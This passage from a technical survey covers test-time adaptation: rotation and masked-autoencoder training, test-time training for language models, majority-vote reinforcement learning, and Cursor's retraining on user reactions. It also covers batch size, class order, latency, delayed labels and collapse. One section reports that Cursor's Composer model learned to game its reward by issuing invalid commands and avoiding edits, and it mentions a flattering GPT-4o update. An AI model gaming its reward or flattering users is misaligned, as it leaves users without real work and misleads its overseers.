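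On frames taken from videos, test-time training with rotation prediction as the second task raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% and on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy on aeroplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues found two likely reasons. Most of the aeroplane images had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero. In others, the aeroplane was surrounded by sky, and even a person often couldn't tell which way up it was, so there is no reason to expect the gradient to be useful. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaced rotation prediction with filling in hidden parts of the image, which does not require an object to have an obvious right way up.

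### Temporary training on examples and long texts

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, so any text supplies its own correct answers. Four methods use this loss or a substitute for it:

| Method | Data | Loss or reward | What changes | How long it lasts |
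|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on solved examples | A few solved examples of the task | Next-token loss on the examples' answers | A LoRA adapter for each task | One task |
| Compressing a long text | The text the model is reading | Next-token loss on that text | Some layers in the last quarter of the network | One text |
| Lowering perplexity | Queries without answers | Next-token loss on the queries | A LoRA adapter | The whole set of queries |
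| Majority-vote rewards | Questions without answers | Agreement with the model's most common answer | The model's main weights | The whole run on a set of questions |

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model on solved examples from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The model must apply the rule to a new grid. From three solved pairs, the system makes three practice puzzles, each hiding one pair's output and giving the other two pairs as examples. It adds flipped, rotated and recoloured versions, up to 250 examples in total, and trains a new adapter on them. The adapted model then solves several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and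 a vote among its answers selects two attempts.

With this procedure, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 400 public validation puzzles rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The practice puzzles were important. In experiments on 80 puzzles with a smaller model, leaving out the transformed versions lost 55% of the puzzles it had solved, and training on single pairs instead of practice puzzles lost 38%. Sharing one adapter across all puzzles lost 24%. (The paper gives the overall gain on these 80 puzzles as 5% to 29%, but its other figures imply 29 puzzles, or 36%.)

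When combined with a system that writes programs, the method scored 62.8% according to the results table, or 61.9% according to the text. Both are slightly above the average human score of 60.2%. The combination scored only 47.5% on puzzles that ARC's organisers keep hidden. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that a larger distribution shift caused the drop, but they had also tuned their settings on 80 of the public puzzles. Newer models score much higher on ARC. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 82.8% in the same table.

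The method also improves accuracy on ordinary text, but by less. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, training on ten solved examples per task raised average accuracy from 50.5% with prompting alone to 57.8%. Accuracy on one task, evaluating Boolean expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. This kind of training avoids the risk of wrong pseudo-labels, but someone has to supply the correct answers.

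A model can also train on a long text as it reads, without solved examples, by predicting each next token. In a standard transformer, attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) limits attention to about the last 8,000 tokens and stores information about earlier text in the model's weights. The model takes a gradient step on the next-token loss after about every 1,000 tokens, or 128 steps for a text of 128,000 tokens. These steps change only the MLP layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. Each of these layers is paired with a second MLP layer that stays fixed, which protects earlier knowledge. The model returns to the same initial weights for each new text.

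Ordinary training does not prepare a model for updates at test time. Tandon and colleagues ran the updates during training as well, and adjusted the initial weights so that the loss would be low after the updates. In a toy network without attention, updates barely helped when the initial weights came from ordinary training, but with initial weights trained this way, the network did almost as well as one with full attention. This is a more reliable way to get useful gradients than relying on two tasks happening to align, because the developers train directly for the result they want.

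"End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context" describes a language model that compresses the text it reads into the weights of some of its layers. The 3-billion-parameter version benefited from longer texts as much as a model with full attention did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. The compression can lose exact details, such as a number mentioned once, that full attention is designed to recall. A server would also have to keep a separate copy of the changed layers for each conversation, since each conversation changes them differently.

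### Learning from unanswered questions

Most users send questions without solved examples. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called TLM, which trains the model on the questions themselves to lower its perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. TLM skips questions with a perplexity below about 20 and gives more weight to those with the highest perplexity, on the theory that the model learns little from familiar questions. It trains only an adapter, partly to limit forgetting.

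A model that gets better at predicting the text of a medical question does not necessarily get better at answering it. Hu and colleagues rely on the condition that Sun and colleagues identified, with predicting the question as the second task and predicting its answer as the main one. They tested this condition on 400 batches of questions with reference answers, and the inner product of the two tasks' gradients was positive or zero in 98.75% of the batches. But each batch contained 50 questions, while TLM updated the model on one question at a time. An average over 50 questions can be positive even if many of the individual updates do harm.

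TLM raised the ROUGE score of Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, from 0.127 to 0.237 on medical questions and from 0.245 to 0.321 on geography questions. ROUGE measures how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces, so it can rise when a model picks up a field's phrasing without becoming more accurate. Accuracy on school mathematics problems, which have exact answers, is stronger evidence, and it rose from 76.1% to 80.7%. Hu and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 20% on specialist subjects, but in their results the finance score of another model, Llama2-13B, rose by only 16%.

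The gains above come from an offline setting. When the system had to answer questions as they arrived and updated the model once per 100 questions, the medical score reached only 0.134 and the geography score 0.279. Agriculture was the exception, with a larger gain online than offline. Entropy minimisation did far worse than TLM. Tent, which uses it, lowered the geography score from 0.245 to 0.078 offline. Hu and colleagues argue that Tent's loss does not account for how each token of an answer depends on the tokens before it.

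Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *TTRL*. For each question, the model writes 64 answers and the system takes the most common result as a pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The system then trains the model on 32 of the answers with GRPO, an algorithm that raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

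Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. The MATH-500 result was nearly as high as with training on the true answers. Unlike in ordinary use, the model trained repeatedly on the same questions it was then tested on, with 80 passes over the AIME questions.

Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its average answer to them fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. It probably learned, in part, to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit or to state them in a form the scoring program could read.

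### How a majority vote rewards a shared error

Voting works when a model's errors are scattered. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors over dozens of other values, the right answer will almost certainly win a vote among 64 samples. But the samples all come from the same model, so many of them can contain the same error. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer will almost certainly win, and taking more samples makes this even more likely.

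Training then strengthens the error. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and the wrong one wins the vote. The expected reward is the probability p of the wrong answer. Its gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.24 for the wrong answer's logit and −0.24 for the right answer's. If training changed the logits directly, a step of size 1 would raise p to about 71%, and a second step to about 79%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this pattern, in which a popular false answer gains votes from round to round.

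Zuo and colleagues argue that many rewards are correct even when the majority vote is wrong. On AIME, the majority answer was initially right for 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the true answer is 12 and the model writes 20 answers: three are 9, one is 12, and the other 16 are all different and wrong. The most common answer, 9, wins the vote. The 16 scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 80% of the rewards are correct.

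This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the rewards can be correct while the update still goes in the wrong direction. In the example, only the three answers of 9, which are wrong, earn a reward. The average reward is 0.15, so GRPO raises the probability of 9 and lowers the probability of the correct answer, 12, and of the scattered errors. The gains on AIME therefore more likely come from questions where the vote was right, and from general habits such as writing shorter answers.

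Shared errors should be more common when there are few possible answers. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is multiple choice, so wrong answers are limited to a few options. In the main experiments, six models' scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 percentage points on GPQA, compared with gains of 7 to 40 points on MATH-500. GPQA also tests knowledge that a model may lack, so the format is only one possible explanation for the difference. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that correct answers can also be in the minority on complex reasoning tasks, where the majority answer may reflect a systematic bias.

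*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong, and using negative labels to rule out other answers. This reduces the noise from narrow votes, but a wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would still be rewarded. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead checks answers with external tools. This works better against errors that most of the model's samples share, because the evidence no longer comes only from the model, but it requires answers that a tool can check.

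### Retraining on users' reactions

Users' reactions are another source of evidence from outside the deployed model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published accounts of two models that it retrains using these reactions. The figures in both accounts are the company's own.

The first model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the company explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

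0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance (expected reward +0.15) and discourages one with a 10% chance (−0.15). The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

To raise the average reward J, Cursor estimates its gradient from recorded suggestions:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ ln π(a | s; θ) · R(s, a)].

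Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gives that action, and R is the reward. E is the average over the model's own actions. After an update, the old records no longer come from the current model, so the company has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. Jain reports that this takes 1.5 to 2 hours at more than 400 million requests a day.

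According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative change, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions, which is useful but does not show that the model got better at predicting edits.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regression. The full cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more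 often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no baselines or error margins with these figures, so it is hard to judge how much the small changes in user behaviour mean.

Each version of Composer stays fixed while in service, so the loop resembles very fast periodic retraining. But a five-hour cycle leaves little time for tests that need human reviewers.

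Reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer had issued an invalid command, such as a faulty attempt to read a file. Invalid commands therefore never earned a negative reward, and Composer began to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

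Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice within an hour, such as an unfinished task. It is much less persuasive for a security flaw in code that appears to work, or for flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

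There is little public evidence that other companies retrain deployed models this often. Jain says most language-model providers release new versions only every few months, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training after the initial phase as mostly complete before deployment. GitHub, which offers a competing tool for suggesting edits, trains dozens of candidate models a month but puts each through offline tests, internal use and a live comparison before release. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software for a loop like Cursor's and suggests trying it first on users who opt in, but this does not show that anyone has deployed it. The evidence for the four language-model methods comes from benchmarks, and Zuo and colleagues leave learning from a live stream of questions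 to future work.

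## What the incoming data must be like: quantity, balance, order and feedback

Most of the image results so far come from tests with large batches, classes in random order and no time limit. A camera on a car, by contrast, delivers one frame at a time, hundreds of consecutive frames may show the same road, and late answers are useless. Under these conditions, a method that helps on a benchmark can do far worse than the source model. Correct labels from the field would help engineers notice this, but labels arrive late, cover only some cases and can depend on the model's own advice.

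### Batch size

When a system recomputes a channel's mean from n independent samples, the estimate typically misses the true mean by σ/√n, where σ is the channel's standard deviation. The error is 0.5 standard deviations for 4 samples, 0.25 for 16 and 0.07 for 200. Because normalisation divides by the standard deviation, the chance makeup of a batch of 4 samples typically shifts all the normalised values in a channel by about 0.5. Each channel gets its own random error.

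The number of independent samples differs from the number of images. Each image contributes a value at every position in the channel, but neighbouring values are similar, so they count as fewer independent samples. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical, so 200 frames may be equivalent to only a few independent images.

*TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how batch size affects error on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The table gives error rates in per cent.

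| Normalisation | 200 images | 64 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics (source model) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Batch statistics only | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 35.7 | 90.0 |
| Fixed blend of the two | 12.2 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| TTN | 11.7 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 18.0 |

Batch statistics alone give lower error than the source model with 16 images but higher error with 4. With a single image the error is 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The fixed blend, from Schneider and colleagues, mixes source and batch statistics in the same proportion throughout the network.

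TTN (test-time normalisation) instead gives each channel in each layer its own weight α, between 0 and 1:

μ = α · μₜ + (1 − α) · μₛ,  σ² = α · σₜ² + (1 − α) · σₛ² + α(1 − α)(μₜ − μₛ)².

As before, s stands for the stored statistics and t for those of the test batch. The last term widens the spread when the two means differ. In the earlier example of a foggy channel, the stored mean is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the test mean is 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With α = 0.5, the blended mean is 0.6 and the blended standard deviation is 0.127, so an input of 0.75 becomes about 1.2. Without the last term it would become 1.9.

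The developers choose the weights α after training and before release. They distort training images and compare the gradients of each channel's scale and shift on the clean and distorted versions. If the gradients point in different directions, the channel is sensitive to distribution shift and starts with a large α. The developers then fine-tune the weights α on labelled distorted images while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Early layers end up relying more on the batch, and deep layers more on the stored values. Lim and colleagues attribute this to early layers carrying an image's style, which a shift changes, and deep layers carrying its content.

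This procedure needs labelled training data, so an operator who receives only a finished model can't use it. It also improves little on the fixed blend. Averaged over the six batch sizes, TTN's error on CIFAR-10-C is 13.9%, against 14.0% for the fixed blend. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, TTN does worse than the fixed blend (42.3% against 40.0%). When images arrive one at a time, its error there is 57.7%, well above the source model's 46.8%.

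Small batches also increase error when there is no shift to correct. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the source model's error was 4.9%. TTN matched this with batches of 200, but its error was 10.0% with single images.

### Adapting from single inputs

Networks with group or layer normalisation compute their statistics from each image separately, so their predictions don't depend on the rest of the batch. Gradient updates remain a problem, because one confidently misclassified image can determine a whole update. When Tent adapted a ResNet-50 with group normalisation to ImageNet-C one image at a time, its accuracy averaged only 24.1%, and was 1.5% on fog.

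These figures come from Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, who propose a method called OriTTA. It gets its targets from the source model instead of from the incoming data:

1. Before deployment, the system makes one synthetic image per class by adjusting pixels until the model confidently assigns the image to that class. From these images and the weights of the final layer, it calculates an ideal position for each class's embeddings.
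2. When a real image arrives, the system checks whether its embedding lies near the ideal position for the predicted class. The limit admits roughly the closest fifth of the plausible embeddings seen so far. If the image qualifies, the system takes a gradient step on the normalisation layers' scales and shifts to align the embedding better with its class.
3. The system keeps one recent, fairly confident image for each predicted class. After every 30 images, it takes another step that pulls up to 20 of these stored images towards their ideal positions, so that it doesn't lose classes that have not appeared for a while.

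The system also returns to the source model if it starts to give the stored images too many identical labels.

When every method restarted from the source model for each corruption, OriTTA's average accuracy was 49.6% with the classes in random order and 49.0% with each class arriving as one block. The best of six other methods reached 46.9% and 46.3%. When the methods adapted through all 15 corruptions without restarting, in random order, OriTTA reached 40.8% and the best other method reached 27.3%.

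Hwang and colleagues also repeated the fog test 100 times with the images in different orders. Three recent methods fell below 5% accuracy in 66, 33 and 62 of the runs, while OriTTA never did. An engineer who tested one of those methods once could easily see a good run and release a system that often fails. The main results show that OriTTA is more stable than other adapting methods, but they leave out the source model, so they don't show how much accuracy an operator would gain by adapting at all.

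### Balance and order

A large batch can still cause errors if most of its images belong to one class. Suppose a channel responds to wheels, with an average value of 1.0 for cars and 0.2 for pedestrians. In a balanced batch the mean is 0.6, so after normalisation cars come out above zero and pedestrians below. On a motorway, where every image shows a car, the batch mean is 1.0 and the cars come out around zero. Pedestrians would also come out around zero in a batch containing only pedestrians, so normalisation removes the difference between the classes that the later layers need.

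Entropy minimisation adds a second problem. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) describes how a series of batches from one class pushes the decision boundary away from that class, since this makes the predictions more confident. When another class appears, the boundary may already have moved past it, so that the system gives the new images the old label.

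Such batches are normal in practice. At 30 frames a second, 64 frames cover about two seconds of video. A bedside monitor sends thousands of readings from the same patient, and a clinic may see only heart patients in the morning. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) point out in *NOTE* that a wearable sensor records sleep for hours but a fall for only a moment.

Gong and colleagues tested the same corrupted CIFAR-10 images in random order, as in the usual benchmark, and in an order that kept many images of a class together. The source model's error was 42.3% in both cases. Recomputing statistics reduced the error to 21.6% in random order but raised it to 73.4% in the grouped order. Tent did better than recomputed statistics in random order, with an error of 18.8%, but worse in the grouped order, with an error of 76.4%.

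TTN reduces this damage but doesn't eliminate it. When Lim and colleagues sorted the images by class, TTN's error was between 28.6% and 35.8% for batches of 2 to 200 images, compared with 18.3% for the source model. Larger batches didn't help, since they mostly contained more images of the same class.

An early response was to leave the network alone and correct only its outputs. LAME, the method of Boudiaf and colleagues, adjusts the predictions within a batch so that images with similar embeddings get similar labels. It repeats the update

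zᵢₖ ∝ qᵢₖ · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ)

until the values settle. Here qᵢₖ is the network's original probability that image i belongs to class k, zᵢₖ is the corrected probability, and wᵢⱼ measures the similarity of images i and j. Suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog", and two very similar images (w = 1) have 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The first update multiplies 0.45 by e^1.8 and 0.55 by e^0.2, which raises the probability of "cat" to 0.80.

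When neighbouring images usually show the same thing, this vote corrects many errors. LAME raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on ordered streams, which included real videos. On balanced streams it didn't improve accuracy, and in the worst cases it lowered it by about half a point. Since the network stays frozen and LAME carries nothing over to the next batch, a bad batch can't harm later ones.

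NOTE, from the same year, does change the network, but protects it from unbalanced batches in two ways. First, its normalisation layers use the stored statistics and adjust them for an image only if that image's own statistics are clearly different. Suppose a channel has 64 positions, a stored mean of 0.5 and a stored standard deviation of 0.1. The expected error of one image's mean is 0.1/√64 = 0.0125, and NOTE ignores differences of up to four times this, or 0.05. If an image's mean is 0.53, the layer therefore uses the stored mean. If it is 0.7, the layer subtracts the 0.05 margin and uses 0.65.

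NOTE's other protection is a memory of 64 images. When the memory is full, a new image whose predicted class is not the most common one there replaces a random image from the most common class. The system takes gradient steps on this more balanced memory once every 64 images, but classifies each new image immediately.

NOTE's error was 21.1% in the grouped order, nearly the same as its 20.1% in random order. Most of the improvement came from the new normalisation layers, which alone reduced the source model's error from 42.3% to 24.6%. The layers can make this correction from a single image, so the order of the images doesn't affect it. Engineers have to build these layers into the network before training it, so they can't add NOTE to an existing model.

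Gong and colleagues also tested data with a natural order. On driving images with artificial rain, recomputing the statistics raised the error from the source model's 12.3% to 35.4%. NOTE's error was 10.9%, but the improvement over the source model was smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit was clearer on movement data from wearable accelerometers, where NOTE reduced the error on new wearers from 62.6% to 51.0%.

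### Changes over years

Corruption benchmarks model change as a sudden loss of image quality. In *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024) studied slower changes in what the images show. They used American school portraits (training images up to 1969, test images from 1970 to 2013), product photographs (up to 2011, then 2012 to 2020) and satellite images of land use (up to 2012, then 2013 to 2017). Their method, STAD, keeps a typical embedding for each class and lets it move gradually from one period to the next. STAD replaces only the network's final layer. The table gives percentage accuracy for balanced batches and for images sorted by class.

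| Method | Portraits, balanced | Portraits, sorted | Products, balanced | Products, sorted | Satellite, balanced | Satellite, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.3 | 81.3 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Batch statistics | 84.5 | 70.5 | 45.7 | 14.5 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| LAME | 81.6 | 82.7 | 56.7 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| STAD | 85.5 | 84.5 | 56.7 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 86.3 |

Recomputing statistics lowered accuracy on products and satellite images even with balanced batches, perhaps because new product designs and buildings change more than just the scale of a network's signals. Tent gave almost the same results, although Schirmer and colleagues searched for the best settings for each competing method.

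On satellite images, STAD gained 17 points when the images arrived sorted by class and nothing when the batches were balanced, so the gain came from the order of the images, not from tracking changes over the years. Real streams are seldom sorted so neatly. The portraits are better evidence that STAD tracks gradual change, because it gained about 4 points there with balanced batches. When Schirmer and colleagues removed the link between one period's typical embeddings and the next period's, accuracy on the portraits fell from 85.5% to 61.0%.

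On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, recomputing the statistics raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 85.4%, while STAD raised it only to 77.0%. An operator therefore needs to know what kind of change to expect before choosing a method.

### Choosing settings without labels

Without labels, engineers can't compare learning rates by accuracy, and the loss is a poor substitute. Boudiaf and colleagues ran entropy minimisation with three learning rates on images grouped by class. The model collapsed with two of them, but an engineer could not have identified those two from the entropy curves.

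They also tuned Tent separately for 12 scenarios, which differed in their corruptions, class balance and order, and tested each scenario's settings on the other 11. In the worst case, accuracy was 66 points lower than the source model's. When they instead chose the single set of settings with the best average, the methods that change the network did no better than leaving it unchanged.

Settings chosen for one release of a network can fail even on another release of the same network. Boudiaf and colleagues chose settings on the original release of ResNet-50 and then used them on a version from another software library. Without adaptation, the two versions had average accuracies of 52.1% and 53.4%. With Tent, accuracy fell to 49.7% on the first and 28.5% on the second.

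*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues made related criticisms in 2023, of sensitivity to settings and the choice of source model, with TTAB, a benchmark that covers more than covariate shift. The choice of which weights to adapt is another setting that can't carry over automatically. Rusak and colleagues found that adapting only the scales and shifts worked best for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, while adapting all the weights worked best for vision transformers.

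*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compares several label-free rules for choosing a method's settings with an "oracle" that uses the true labels. The best label-free rules were fairly reliable but fell well short of the oracle, and using them could change which method ranked first. A published ranking based on settings tuned with labels may therefore not hold for an operator who has no labels. The choice of rule matters less for some methods. MEMO, which adapts using altered copies of one image, had an accuracy between 59.3% and 61.3% on CIFAR-100-C under every rule, against 53.6% for the source model. An operator without labels has good reason to prefer such a method to one with a higher tuned score but a larger risk of failure.

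Another option is to pay people for a few labels. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes a system that uses recent history to choose which batches to label within a fixed budget. Varying the method's settings changed the average error by at most 0.5 points. Labels chosen this way are useful for training, but the selected batches differ from the rest, so the operator needs a separate random sample to estimate accuracy fairly.

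### Late answers

Benchmarks usually supply the next batch only after a method has finished adapting. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) reports that methods generally do worse when batches keep arriving during adaptation, whatever the batch size. In that test, a second model makes predictions for batches that arrive while the system is busy. Sreeram and colleagues consider this setup too generous for small devices, which may not be able to run two models at once.

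The paper's strictest test supplies 64 images every 39.9 milliseconds, barely enough time for the source model to process them. A method misses any batches that arrive while it is still busy and scores nothing for them, so its score is the share of batches it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those batches. The table shows averages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. CMF, a gradient-based method, had the highest accuracy on 10 of the 15 corruptions when time was unlimited.

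| Method | Time per batch | Accuracy with unlimited time | Batches answered | Score under the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 100% | 18.2% |
| Batch statistics | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 97.2% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 41.2% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 25.1% | 11.5% |

CMF dropped from first place to below the source model in a test representing a fully loaded server, which Sreeram and colleagues compare to one handling about 53 cameras. When the time between batches was four times as long, the ranking was almost the same as with unlimited time.

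In a second test, the system answers every batch but late answers lose value. At the strictest setting, an answer is worth half as much if the user waits 50 ms. Tent predicts before it takes its gradient step, so the user's wait consists of the previous batch's update (56.1 ms) plus the current prediction (41.1 ms). That is 57.3 ms more than the 39.9 ms allowed for the source model. The value of the answer is

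1/(1 + 57.3/(50 − 39.9)) ≈ 0.15,

which reduces Tent's accuracy of 42.9% to a score of about 6.5%.

A third test limits the total extra computing time, as a drone's battery might, and stops adaptation when that time runs out. With one second available per corruption, the gradient-based methods used up this time within the first few per cent of the batches. All but one then had an accuracy of 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to running averages of the normalisation statistics that were based on too few images when adaptation stopped. The exception, SHOT-IM, had kept the source model's averages and stayed at 32.2%. Switching adaptation off is therefore a safe fallback only if the system also returns to statistics known to work.

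Across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, CMF came first in only 29 and did worse than the source model in 79. LAME did worse than the source model in all 240, but the images came in random order, which does not suit LAME. The exact rankings also depend on the hardware.

Larger batches take longer to collect, which can delay predictions. A single camera running at 30 frames a second needs about two seconds to fill a batch of 64, and a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 60 metres in that time. A system that waits for a full batch before predicting is too slow for driving, even if adaptation takes no time. NOTE avoids this delay by predicting from each image as it arrives and updating later.

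### Labels that arrive late or depend on the model

Online fine-tuning can use real outcomes instead of pseudo-labels, but those outcomes take time to arrive. Suppose a hospital's model predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, and 20% do, spread evenly over the month. Six days after a group of patients goes home, 4% have returned, and the hospital can't yet confirm the outcome for any of the others. If it trains the model only on confirmed outcomes, every example is a returning patient. If it labels everyone else as not returning, the return rate appears to be 4% instead of 20%. Waiting the full 30 days gives correct labels, but the model adapts to any change at least a month late.

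Labels also cover only selected cases. If doctors take a tissue sample only from skin marks that a model flags as suspicious, they find out which of its warnings were false but not which cancers it missed. If the records list the untested marks as harmless, further training teaches the model to keep missing such cancers.

The hardest case is a model whose advice changes the outcome. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, unless doctors treat them early. A model flags 160 patients, of whom 80 would develop sepsis, so half of its warnings are correct and it finds 80% of the cases. Doctors treat everyone it flags, which prevents sepsis in 60 of the 80. The hospital's records then look like this:

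| Patients | Sepsis without early treatment | Sepsis in the records |
|---|---|---|
| 160 flagged | 80 | 20 |
| 840 not flagged | 20 | 20 |

According to the records, only 20 of the 160 warnings (12.5%) were correct, and the model found half of the 40 cases. The 60 patients whom the model helped most look like false alarms in the records. If the treatment had worked every time, every warning would have looked false.

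Suppose the hospital retrains the model on these records and issues a warning when the predicted risk is above 20%. The new model estimates that patients like the 160 have a risk of 12.5%, so it stops flagging them. Doctors no longer treat them early, and the number of sepsis cases rises from 40 back to 100. When the model is retrained again, its risk estimate rises and the warnings return. The patients and the disease haven't changed, and every label correctly records what happened. The mistake is using labels that record whether patients developed sepsis to predict whether they would have developed it without treatment.

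Recording each treatment and giving it to the model as an input helps only if some similar patients went untreated. Here the doctors treated everyone the model flagged, so there is nobody to compare them with. The hospital could create a comparison by hiding a random tenth of the warnings. About 8 of those 16 patients would develop sepsis, which would reveal the true risk of 50%. But treatment would have prevented about 6 of those cases, so few hospitals could justify the experiment. It might be acceptable for a minor complication or a treatment of doubtful value. A safer source of labels is a trial period before release, in which the model makes predictions that nobody sees and doctors treat patients as usual. Those labels don't depend on the model's advice, but they become outdated as patients and treatments change, which is the problem updating was meant to solve.

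## Collapse during long adaptation, and resetting the model

When labels are late or missing, a model can keep adapting for weeks without anyone knowing whether it still works. The worst outcome is collapse, in which the model gives one or a few answers to nearly every input, such as a classifier that labels every picture "dog". The simplest remedy is to restore the source model from time to time, but this also discards anything useful the model has learned while adapting.

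### What counts as collapse

A collapsed model's predictions hardly depend on the images it is given, whereas a model that misclassifies 40% of its images can still make predictions that depend on what they show. Collapse also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a driving model that adapts to snow may get better in snow but worse on summer roads. A collapsed model fails in both conditions.

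"Neural collapse", the regularity behind NEO's correction, keeps the classes apart, whereas collapse during adaptation merges them. Besides the tight, evenly spread classes that NEO relies on, *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists two more properties of neural collapse: the final layer's weights line up with the class means, and the model in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

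Some researchers also say a model has collapsed whenever its accuracy falls below the source model's. This definition is easy to apply on a benchmark, but it includes models that still give varied answers and are only a point or two less accurate.

### How errors build up

Entropy minimisation can favour a useless model over a good one. With two classes, a classifier that is always right with 95% confidence has an entropy of about 0.20 nats. A classifier that predicts "dog" for every input with 100% confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

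A small error can start a model toward collapse. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score s and calculates the probability of "dog" as p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that positive scores mean dog and negative scores mean cat. An entropy step pushes each score away from zero in proportion to |s| · p(1 − p). After distribution shift, the average dog scores 1 and the average cat scores −1. A few wrong pseudo-labels then add 0.2 to every score, which moves the dog to 1.2 and the cat to −0.8. The step pushes the dog up by 0.21 and the cat down by 0.17. If the model can only move both scores together, they rise by the average of the two pushes, about 0.02. The rise is 0.05 when the error reaches 0.5, and 0.10 when it reaches 1.0. Beyond that point the average cat also has a positive score, so the step pushes both scores up.

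However, an error of 0.2 shrinks when the classes are far apart. With the dog at 3 and the cat at −3, the step pushes the cat down by 0.15 and the dog up by only 0.12. This may partly explain why the same method can work under a mild shift and collapse under a severe one.

Many methods try to get steadier pseudo-labels from a second copy of the model, called the teacher. The system trains the first copy, the student, to agree with the teacher, and moves the teacher slowly towards the student:

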